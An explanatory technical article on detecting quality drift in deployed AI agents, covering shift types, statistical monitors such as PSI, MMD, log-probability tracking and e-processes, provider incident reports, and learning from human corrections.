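# Detecting and correcting drift in deployed AI agents, and learning from human corrections

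## What drifts in a deployed agent, and how the correction loop works

An AI agent is a system built around a large language model (a program trained on text that can read and write it) that carries out tasks by taking actions. It looks up an order, edits a file or sends a message, reads the result, then chooses its next step. Companies use agents for customer service, programming and office work. They test an agent before launch, but conditions change afterwards. Customers start asking about other things, the company rewrites its rules, a supplier updates the software that the agent calls, or a provider alters the model. *Drift* is any such change over time, relative to a stated baseline, in an agent's inputs, the right answers, its tools or its underlying model. Much drift is harmless. A *harmful shift* is drift that pushes the agent's error rate or cost past a tolerance set by the operator.

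### Agents, runs and quality dimensions

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic system as one that receives a goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts by calling tools (outside software such as an order database), observes the results, revises its plan, and repeats until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. Under this definition, people also check the system far less often than it acts. This makes drift hard to see, so they need statistics to tell whether the agent has got worse.

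A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports on a live customer-service agent at the food-delivery company Keeta. It represents a run as a sequence that starts with the initial state of the order, continues with what the agent sees, what it does and what the tool returns at each step, and ends with the business outcome. The procedures, tools and prompts in force during the run are recorded separately, because the same actions can be right under one set of procedures and wrong under another.

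A *quality dimension* is one separately measured aspect of the agent's work, such as correctness, tone or compliance with policy. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the helpfulness and correctness of replies that a model suggested to support staff at Airbnb, the correctness of the sources cited, and how often staff adopted the replies. Its results support keeping these scores separate, because a single blended score would have hidden a fall in citation correctness. Training the model on replies that staff had clearly preferred raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation correctness from 0.123 to 0.109. Training it only on the preferred replies that staff had also adopted gave 0.718 for helpfulness and 0.137 for citation correctness.

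### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that drafts 1,000 refund replies a day. Staff can edit each draft before sending it. Separately, an auditor checks the unedited versions of 50 drafts a day, the *audit sample*, chosen at random from all 1,000. At launch, 5% of drafts are defective, so the agent writes 50 bad drafts a day and the auditor sees two or three of them on average.

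Then the shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates the agent's instructions. Another 50 drafts a day that would have been correct under the old policy are now wrong. The defect rate rises to 10%, and the auditor can expect to find five defects a day.

### Changes in requests and in right answers

Let x be the input, here the customer's message and order record, and y the right output, here the correct decision on the refund. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines dataset shift as any change in the joint distribution P(x, y). That distribution factorises in two equivalent ways:

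P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y)

The standard types of shift differ in which factor moves and which stays put.

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays fixed. For example, many more customers may ask about gift cards after a holiday sale, though the right answer to each question hasn't changed. The agent can still make errors more often. If it errs on 24% of gift-card requests and 4% of all others, its overall error rate rises from 5% to 10% when gift-card requests grow from 5% to 30% of traffic. This is the same doubling that the policy change caused, but it has a different source and needs a different remedy.

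*Label shift* is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays fixed. Suppose a courier strike raises the share of customers who are owed a refund from 20% to 50%. Among customers owed a refund, 60% write that their parcel has not arrived, compared with 20% of the others. By Bayes' theorem, a customer who writes this has a 43% chance of being owed a refund before the strike and a 75% chance during it. So P(y | x) can change under label shift too, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out. The share of customers sending that message also rises, from 28% to 40%, and an operator who sees only the messages might mistake the strike for covariate shift. An operator cannot distinguish the two from data alone when the right answers for the new data are unknown, which is the setting that *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023)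 treats.

*Concept drift* is a change in P(y | x) because the rule that connects requests to right answers has changed. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in loan policy as a common example, and the new refund window is the same kind of event. (Writers on data streams often use "concept drift" loosely, for any change at all.)

Whether a new policy counts as concept drift depends partly on what the operator puts into x. If the agent reads the current policy along with each request, a new policy is a new input, and a model that follows whatever policy it reads should handle it. Jiang and colleagues aim for this by training on failures from several policy versions, each judged against the policy in force at the time. In the refund shop, the text the agent reads never changed, so the same x now calls for a different y.

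### Why latency and error logs miss it

*MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recommends that operators log each tool call's tool name, input hash (a short fingerprint of the input), latency, output size and any error code. A change in the refund policy affects none of these. Customers still write the same messages, the agent looks up the same orders and drafts the same replies just as quickly, and the database returns no errors.

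Neither P(x) nor the agent's behaviour P(a | x), where a is the agent's draft, has changed. The joint distribution P(x, a) is therefore unchanged, as is the distribution of any statistic that depends on x and a alone. Latency and error codes do not depend on y either. Only the match between a and y has changed, so a more sophisticated monitor of the same logs would do no better. The operator needs some source of information about y, such as an audit, edits by staff who know the new policy, a judge model (a language model that scores another model's outputs) given the new policy, or a message from whoever rewrote the policy. The message takes the least work but is easy to forget.

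### Changed tools and changed models

Agents also drift for reasons unrelated to their users. A new version of a tool or model changes the agent's own behaviour, P(a | x), while the requests and the right answers stay the same.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a server publishes a list of tools with descriptions and the model chooses from it. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the version histories of 515 MCP servers and found that the latest versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. To measure the effect, they had language models rewrite the tools of 123 servers following the patterns they had observed, and ran 12 models on 201 tasks with the original and the rewritten tools. Task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The size of the drop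 is a rough guide at best, because both models have newer successors and the edits, unlike the version histories, were simulated.

The same tool call can do different things in different versions of a tool without producing an error. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested two versions of GitHub's MCP server with a request to create a code repository that left out the privacy setting. Version 1.4.0 defaulted to a private repository and version 1.3.0 to a public one. If a call written for the newer version were executed by the older one, it would succeed and make the repository public. In another product, two versions had the same relevant description, but in read-only mode one altered the database and the other refused, so comparing tool descriptions would not have caught the difference. Operators also cannot count on the agent to notice. In an experiment cited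 by *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), Kraishan injected faults into tools and found that agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

The model itself can change, because providers update its weights (its learned parameters), safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the endpoint, the address that customers call (*Test Before You Deploy*, 2026). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks on 189 endpoints from 10 providers over more than four months, and concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive.

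This section groups prompts and settings with the model because changing them has the same kind of effect. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming agent, complained for six weeks that it had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that its developer, Anthropic, traced the problems to three unrelated product changes, each affecting a different slice of traffic, with the model weights unchanged. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, one change lowered the default amount of reasoning to cut latency. Users quickly found the agent less intelligent, though a latency chart would have shown an improvement. Anthropic wrote that it had trouble at first telling the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and that neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations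 initially reproduced the problems. Since the model's own developer lost weeks this way, a company that rents a model should expect similar delays.

### A single run going off course

Syed and colleagues also use the word "drift" for an agent that strays from its goal over the steps of one run, which is a separate problem. For example, the refund agent might misread an order number at its second step and then reason correctly about the wrong order. At a defect rate of 5%, fifty drafts a day are defective even when nothing in the world has changed. Drift here means a change in the defect rate across many runs, so one bad run is weak evidence of it.

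Drift and errors within a single run interact because errors compound. If a run has ten steps, each independently 99% reliable, and any mistake spoils the result, 9.6% of runs fail. At 98% reliability per step, 18.3% fail. Real agents sometimes recover from their mistakes, so fewer runs fail than these figures suggest, but a slight change in a tool that the agent uses at every step can still cause a large change in finished work. An operator can rescue one run by retrying a step or handing the case to a person, but correcting drift requires changing the agent.

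### Once round the loop

Operators who deal with drift systematically go round a loop: log, measure, raise an alarm, repair or switch, collect corrections, retrain, test, release.

Logs have to record enough to reconstruct a failure later. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for more than 30,000 NVIDIA employees whose logs hold the question, the answer, the prompts, the documents retrieved and the time each component took. Measuring is harder, because few users give feedback and those who do are disproportionately dissatisfied. Users of that assistant clicked "thumbs down" 495 times in three months, against roughly 2,000 queries a week, so complaints covered about 2% of queries. The refund shop's random audit avoids that bias but takes an auditor's time. Since the number of defects in 50 drafts varies from day to day, the shop also needs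 a statistical rule for when to raise an alarm.

After an alarm, the next step is to diagnose the cause. Jiang and colleagues first decide whether the model or some other component caused each failure, and send faulty procedures and tools to their owners for repair. Without this step, they argue, training may teach the model to compensate for a broken part. The refund shop's problem is a stale instruction, which somebody should correct that afternoon, because retraining would be slow and indirect. Where the cause is less obvious, the shop can go back to an earlier model or pass the affected cases to staff. *Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes another method that needs no training, in which experts' corrections become explicit rules. A separate layer applies these rules to the agent's output, and people can edit or withdraw them at once.

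Fixing faults in the model itself requires examples of better work. A *correction* is a person's edit, override or replacement of something the agent produced. Each correction provides a worse and a better answer to the same request, and these pairs can be used to train the model on preferences. In the Airbnb pilot, 40 support staff each annotated about 11 cases a day alongside their normal work, for a total of more than 5,000. The time needed to update the models fell from three months to weeks.

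The retrained agent must then pass a *release gate*, a set of checks it has to clear before it reaches users. At Keeta, a candidate must score at least as well as the deployed version in simulation and inspection combined, perform well enough in a live comparison with GPT-5.4, the proprietary model it is meant to replace, and get a person's approval. Over five rounds, the share of conversations that inspection judged bad fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4. The inspection relied on an outside language model, so it may have missed some bad conversations. Accuracy in simulation also rose, from 93.0% to 94.1%, and user satisfaction went from 4.6 percentage points below GPT-5.4 to roughly level with it.

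Releasing the new agent starts the loop again, but its outputs now shape the logs and corrections that will later be used to evaluate and train it. This makes the process a *feedback loop*.

### What NIST found about practice

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of the field, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The survey draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, with over 250 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society. Two reviewers sorted participants' comments by theme. The survey lists difficulties that practitioners report but does not measure how common each one is, and its literature review stopped at June 2025.

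The survey sorts monitoring into six categories. It separates *functionality* monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended, from *operational* monitoring, which checks whether the service stays up and consistent. After the policy change, the refund agent would pass operational checks but fail functionality checks. The survey lists detecting performance degradation and drift as a known obstacle in functionality monitoring. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale, and how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention would affect drift monitoring. *SoK* (2026), a review of reusable agent skills, likewise found proactive drift detection "largely absent from current systems".

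The survey lists performance baselines and thresholds as a gap, meaning an under-explored area. Participants asked whether anyone had established baselines, and wanted thresholds for how much deviation should trigger a review. The refund shop has a baseline of 5% only because it audited from the start, and it still has to decide whether 7% should trigger a review.

The other main barrier in the survey is a lack of ground truth, meaning reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. Labels from live use often arrive late, cost too much or never come. They can also go out of date. The shop's test questions from before the policy change still have the 30-day answers, so an agent that follows the new policy would lose marks on them.

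## Measuring changes in user requests and in the underlying model

Correct answers may take weeks to arrive, but an operator can check for changes without them by comparing this month's requests with last month's, and the model's current responses to a fixed test prompt with its earlier ones. The requests are available immediately, and the operator can send the prompt at any time. These comparisons take little effort, but they show only that something has changed, not whether the agent's work has got worse.

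### Turning messages into numbers

To compare two *windows* of traffic (say, one week of messages in March and one in June), a program needs a numerical description of each message. Most systems use an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from a text. The model computes a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a common method averages these lists to get the embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings. "Where is my parcel?" and "The delivery never came" share no words, but their embeddings should be close together.

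Some embedding models respond to drift much better than others. *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of turning text into numbers. Its experiments altered the mix of topics in two collections of online posts by known amounts, and also used Amazon food reviews from successive years. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding, responded poorly. Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embedding models responded well, though none was consistently the best. The ranking is dated because newer embedding models have since appeared, but an operator can still copy the method by mixing a known share of unusual messages into old traffic and checking that the monitor responds.

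### Comparing two windows of traffic

The *population stability index* (PSI), long used in credit scoring, compares how often each topic comes up. The operator sorts the messages into topics and works out each topic's share of the old window, pᵢ, and of the new window, qᵢ. Then:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

For the refund shop's holiday sale, described in the previous section, the calculation might look like this:

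| Topic | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel not arrived | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| Damaged item | 30% | 22% | 0.025 |
| Wrong size | 25% | 18% | 0.023 |
| Gift card | 5% | 30% | 0.448 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.525 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. This rule doesn't account for sample size. With B topics and n messages in each window, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 2(B − 1)/n. For 4 topics and 1,000 messages that is 0.006, but for 100 topics it is about 0.2, well above the 0.1 threshold even though nothing has changed. PSI also misses changes within a topic. For example, if customers with late parcels start writing in Spanish, that topic's share of messages stays the same.

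Gupta and colleagues automate the step of defining topics. Their program uses k-means to find k centre points among the old window's embeddings, then assigns every old and new message to the cluster with the nearest centre. It compares each cluster's share of messages in the two windows using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how far each window is from the average of the two. Unlike PSI, it stays finite when a cluster is empty in one window. Its maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69, and its value for the table above is 0.06. Using more clusters made the monitor more sensitive, but the gains levelled off at between 6 and 10 clusters. Because the centres come from old traffic, each message on a new subject goes to the nearest old cluster, and the shares barely change if such messages spread evenly over the clusters.

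*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) needs no topics or clusters. It uses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that gives two embeddings a similarity score, near 1 if they are close together and near 0 if they are far apart. With x and x′ standing for random old messages, y and y′ for random new ones, and E for an average over pairs:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

If the average similarity is 0.60 between old messages, 0.58 between new messages and 0.52 between an old and a new one, then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.52 = 0.14. It would be close to zero if both windows came from the same distribution. To check whether 0.14 could be due to chance, the operator runs a *permutation test*, shuffling the messages between the two windows many times and recalculating MMD² after each shuffle. If few shuffles produce a value of at least 0.14, chance is an unlikely explanation.

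MMD is weak at detecting rare new requests. If a fraction ε of the new traffic is of a new kind and the rest is unchanged, MMD² is ε² times what it would be if all the new traffic were of that kind. So when a new type of refund fraud makes up 1% of messages, MMD² is one ten-thousandth of that value. The kernel's width also matters, because a very wide kernel makes all messages look alike.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old messages from new ones, then test it on equal numbers of each that it was not trained on. If nothing has changed, it will be right about half the time. In the gift-card example, the best classifier that used only the topic would label gift-card messages "new" and all others "old", and be right 62.5% of the time. The operator can read the messages the classifier most confidently labels as new, which often reveals what has changed. But a classifier can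 succeed by using trivial differences, such as a mention of Christmas or a footer that a new phone app adds to every message. A weak classifier can also miss a real difference, so a score of 50% does not prove that the windows match.

*MAUVE*, which researchers designed for comparing machine-written with human-written text, measures how much two windows overlap. The program clusters the embeddings, which turns the windows into two lists of shares, P and Q. It then forms mixtures R = λP + (1 − λ)Q for values of λ between 0 and 1, and calculates how far P and Q each lie from every mixture using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

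KL(P‖R) = Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ / Rᵢ)

KL(P‖R) is large when the old window contains many requests that are rare in the mixture, and KL(Q‖R) is large when the new window does. After rescaling, each mixture gives one point on a curve, and MAUVE is the area under that curve. Identical windows score 1, and windows with almost no overlap score near 0, but a score of 0.5 does not mean that half of the messages have changed. The score depends on the embedding model, the number of clusters and the sample size, so an operator should compare it with the score for two random samples of the same traffic. Like PSI, MAUVE misses changes within a cluster.

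### Why a large change can be harmless

The harm from a change in requests depends on how well the agent handles the requests that have become more common. The holiday sale doubled the refund agent's error rate only because the agent did much worse on gift cards than on other topics. If it had made errors on 5% of requests in every topic, the sale would not have changed its error rate, but the PSI would still have been 0.525.

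A small change can also do harm. Suppose that requests about split payments grow from 1% to 4% of traffic, and that the agent gets 90% of them wrong but only 4% of everything else. Its overall error rate rises from 4.9% to 7.4%, yet the PSI, with split payments as one topic and everything else as another, is just 0.04. An alarm on PSI would go off for the harmless sale but not for this change. The measures in this section are therefore most useful for choosing what to check. If gift-card requests suddenly rise, for example, it makes sense to audit 50 gift-card drafts, but the rise alone is a poor reason to retrain the agent.

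### LENS: real prompts and their effect on quality

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies how closely changes in real requests correlate with worse responses. Its framework, LENS, draws on WildChat, a collection of a million queries sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 by people who got free access in return for their data. Seegmiller and Preum kept about 479,000 opening prompts that a filter had classed as English, along with the responses.

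They split these prompts by time, user group and place. For time, they cut the data into 12 equal blocks in date order. For user groups, they grouped people by when they first appeared and how often they wrote. For place, they used nine cities and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo. A *setting* pairs training prompts from one part of the data with test prompts from another, such as training on Tokyo and testing on California. Of the 192 settings, 64 were across time, 56 across user groups and 72 across places.

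Seegmiller and Preum trained three open models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B) on each of the 27 training sets shared across the settings, which gave 81 models. They also trained "oracle" models on data that matched the test prompts in time, user group or place but did not include those prompts. In each setting, a model and an oracle both answered 100 test prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the better response or called a tie.

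| Shift | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Across user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Across places | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Random pairs of samples from WildChat scored 0.96 on MAUVE, so prompts clearly differed in all three respects. In a small exploratory reading of 90 pairs of prompts, Seegmiller and Preum found that later prompts tended to be longer and to include explicit formatting instructions, while earlier ones were more casual.

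The abstract describes the effect on quality as "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average of the three loss rates in the table, each of which is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the oracle's response. It doesn't mean that quality fell by 73%, because a loss rate doesn't measure how much better the preferred response was. A model whose every response was very slightly worse could lose 100% of its comparisons. The time split most closely resembles an ordinary deployment as it ages. In that split, the older model had a modest disadvantage, losing 44% of comparisons and winning 37%. The disadvantage tended to grow as the training data got older.

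The results also show that a distance score predicts harm poorly. Prompts overlapped more across user groups than across time, yet the loss rate across user groups was nearly twice as high. The Tokyo and California prompts had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average across time, but models trained on Tokyo and tested on California lost 77% of comparisons.

The study's design may explain part of this gap. In the comparison across time, the oracle's training data also included the earlier months, so the two models learned from similar data, whereas in the comparisons across user groups and places they learned from entirely different people. Heavy users also sent many variants of the same template, so some oracles may have trained on near-copies of their test prompts, which would exaggerate their lead.

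The choice of measure also matters. *Perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was slightly lower across user groups than between random samples. A monitor relying on perplexity would have found no change in the comparison where models lost 87% of the time.

These loss rates may not apply to a current agent. Seegmiller and Preum trained small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on at most 10,000 prompts each. A company that rents a large general model and only writes instructions for it will probably see a weaker effect. The prompts date from 2023 and 2024, when many people were new to chatbots, and they are opening messages rather than tasks for an agent with tools. GPT-4o was also the only judge of quality.

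### Checking a rented model with fixed prompts

A company that rents a model through an endpoint cannot inspect the model itself. The most direct way to notice a change is to send the same prompts at intervals and compare the responses. Responses vary even when the model has not changed, because the model normally samples each token from a probability distribution. The company therefore has to send each prompt several times in each round and compare the earlier and later responses statistically.

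Repeatedly testing a model gets expensive. DailyBench, a public project that tested five models four times a day, closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* compares the cost and accuracy of three methods for detecting model changes on TinyChange, a benchmark of 290 altered copies of five small open models. The alterations include brief extra training, deleting some of the weights and adding random noise to them. The study reports accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a method gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

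| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD between 50-token responses to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The costs are based on the price of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Log-probability tracking is over 1,000 times cheaper than either alternative. It also had higher measured accuracy than the algebra questions, but this difference is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 for log-probability tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for the algebra questions). For a company with an agent, a saved set of its own tasks has an advantage not shown in the table. If the agent starts failing those tasks, the company knows that the change matters.

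### Tracking log probabilities

Before a model produces a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities (the *log probabilities*) with the response. These carry far more information than the chosen token alone. For example, if the probability of the top token falls from 60% to 55%, the response will usually look the same, but the log probability will change.

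The tracking method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return. The log probabilities fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, because the provider processes requests in batches of varying size and on different machines. So the customer collects N responses in each of two periods and averages the log probability of each token i in each period, giving āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾. With m different tokens in total, the test statistic is the average gap:

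S = (1/m) Σ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce a gap this large. In the laboratory, with ten responses in each period, the method could detect a single step of extra training on one conversation. It could reliably detect the deletion of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the algebra questions required the deletion of about 6% of the weights and the MMD method required half. All three methods had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a common form of training that makes much smaller changes to the model.

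For their hourly checks of 189 live endpoints, the researchers used a much stricter rule. They counted a change only if S rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded 1.0. An S of 1.0 means that the probability of a typical token has changed by a factor of about 2.7. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At least one of the 37 was probably superficial, because the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said that it makes changes regularly.

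The method works only on endpoints that return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them. A provider could also recognise the test prompt and return stored results for it.

### A cheaper test that needs only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for endpoints that return only text. The test uses *border inputs*, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied, or very nearly tied, as the most likely next token.

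The test depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of token is. Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are plausible, and the model's raw score for A exceeds its score for B by d. At temperature τ, the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^(−d/τ)). Suppose a small change to the model then raises d by 0.02. If the tokens were tied before the change, the probability of A rises from 50% to 50.5% at a temperature of 1, which is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 50% to 88%. If A was already ahead by 1, the model picks it essentially every time at the low temperature, both before and after the change.

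Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They define a signal-to-noise ratio that determines how well the best possible test can detect a small change in the model. As the temperature approaches zero, this ratio falls to zero for prompts with a single top token, but for prompts whose top tokens are tied, it grows without limit for almost every direction in which the model's weights might change.

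To find border inputs, the customer sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Rounding and small fluctuations in the provider's hardware make ties common, although exact ties should almost never occur in theory. The customer then samples five border inputs 50 times each as a reference. At each later check, the customer samples the same five inputs three times each and measures how far the mix of answers has moved from the reference.

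A single border input would give many false alarms, because when two tokens are exactly tied, three samples all give the same token a quarter of the time. This happens for all five inputs at once in only about one in 1,000 checks.

On altered copies of nine small models, the test reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best existing text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Chauvin and colleagues then looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints and found them on 78%, though some of these endpoints charged for extra reasoning tokens on every query.

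They also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. A customer who had tuned an agent's instructions to the old model would want to know about the switch, even if the new model is better.

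Neither this test nor log-probability tracking shows whether a change is good or bad, or what caused it. Both are best used as cheap checks, with the customer running a larger set of saved tasks when either one detects a change.

### When providers degrade their own models

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse responses. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the reports to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models:

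- From 5 August, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that it had set up for an upcoming version with a longer context window (the amount of text a model can read at once). At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to those servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
- On 25 August, a faulty setting began to give high probabilities to unsuitable tokens, so some English responses contained Thai or Chinese characters.
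- On 26 August, new code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token. It depended on how many requests the server was processing together, so a prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic released its first fix on 2 September, four weeks after the misrouting began. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Reports of the problem also conflicted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got repeated bad responses while others noticed nothing. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its live systems.

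An outside monitor might well have missed the misrouting too. If a customer had sent one test prompt an hour while 0.8% of requests were being misrouted, there would have been an 82% chance that none of a day's 24 prompts reached a wrong server. The tests described above look for a change that affects every request, and they are much worse at detecting a fault that affects only a few.

Later cases were harder to attribute to the model. In October 2025, the team behind Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, investigated complaints that it had got worse. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found no single large fault and blamed a combination of smaller problems and gradual changes in behaviour, some of which new features had encouraged.

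When Claude Code's quality declined in spring 2026, the API that other companies use was unaffected, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Tracking the API's log probabilities would therefore not have detected the decline. One of the faults began when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. From then on, Claude Code discarded the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Saved prompts that each start a new session would not have triggered this fault.

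Another fault was an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task required more. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

Customers can also look for changes in their own logs. In *Codex Got Better because Claude Code Got Weird*, anthonymaio describes how one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files to measure the agent's behaviour instead of relying on a general sense that it had declined. Such logs cover long and interrupted sessions that a short test prompt cannot reproduce, but differences over time may come from changes in the user's tasks rather than in the agent.

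Providers' status pages may not help much early in an incident. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, covering three of its API services. In its first notice, OpenAI gave no cause and did not say whether speed, reliability or response quality had suffered.

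## Testing whether quality has fallen when few answers are checked

An operator needs checked answers to tell whether quality has fallen, but these are scarce. The refund shop audits 50 drafts a day. At the launch defect rate of 5%, it finds five or more defects on about one day in ten. At 10%, the rate after the policy change, it finds three or fewer on one day in four. A single day's count therefore can't reliably show whether the defect rate has risen, and the shop has to combine evidence from several days.

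Staff edits can't replace this audit, because staff choose which drafts to correct (a later section covers the resulting bias).

### Why a daily significance test raises false alarms

An ordinary significance test gives the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if nothing has changed. The operator raises an alarm when that probability is below a chosen level, often 5%. If the defect rate is still 5%, the probability of six or more defects in 50 drafts is 3.8%, so the shop might raise an alarm at six. But that is the false-alarm rate for a single day, and over 30 days in which nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.962³⁰, or 69%.

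Pooling all the data so far and retesting it each day has the same flaw. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a standard lower confidence bound with a 10% error rate. At any one sample size, the bound was wrong about 10% of the time. But when they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of simulations in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, ran a 5% test on a rolling window at every new observation, which the paper calls the industry default. This raised a false alarm on 75% of simulated streams in which nothing changed.

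Making each day's test stricter would reduce false alarms. The *Bonferroni correction* does this by dividing the acceptable false-alarm probability among all the tests. A shop that monitors indefinitely has no fixed number of tests, so it would have to give each later test a smaller share. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this makes less use of the same data, giving looser bounds at every sample size than a method designed for continuous monitoring.

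### Adding up evidence with a likelihood ratio

Methods designed for continuous monitoring keep a running total of evidence. The simplest way to build one is to compare two hypotheses, here that the defect rate is still 5% and that it has risen to 10%. For each audited reply, the shop divides the probability of the result under the second hypothesis by its probability under the first. This is the *likelihood ratio*:

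- a defect gives 0.10 / 0.05 = 2
- a good reply gives 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.947

The shop starts with 1 and multiplies it by the ratio for each reply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which a defect adds ln(2) = 0.693 and a good reply adds ln(0.947) = −0.054. A day with five defects in 50 replies therefore raises the sum by about 1.03, and a day with two lowers it by 1.21.

When the defect rate is 5%, the average change per reply is 0.05 × 0.693 − 0.95 × 0.054 = −0.0167, so the sum tends to fall. When the defect rate is 10%, the average change is 0.10 × 0.693 − 0.90 × 0.054 = +0.0207, so the sum tends to rise.

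The running product, M, is an example of an *e-process*, a measure of evidence that the shop can check at any time. Its key property is that the expected multiplier is exactly 1 if the defect rate is 5%:

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1

This resembles a fair bet, because a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on defects in this way has no expected profit if the defect rate is 5%, and an expected loss if it is lower. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) gives the general definition, which is that each multiplier must be non-negative and its expected value, given the past, must be at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true.

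*Ville's inequality*, from 1939, limits how often such a gambler can get rich by luck. If the defect rate has not risen, then for any α between 0 and 1:

P(M ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

This is because gamblers who stop on reaching $100 still have at most $1 on average, so no more than 1% of them can ever reach it. The shop can therefore raise an alarm when M reaches 100, and the chance of it ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however often it looks at M.

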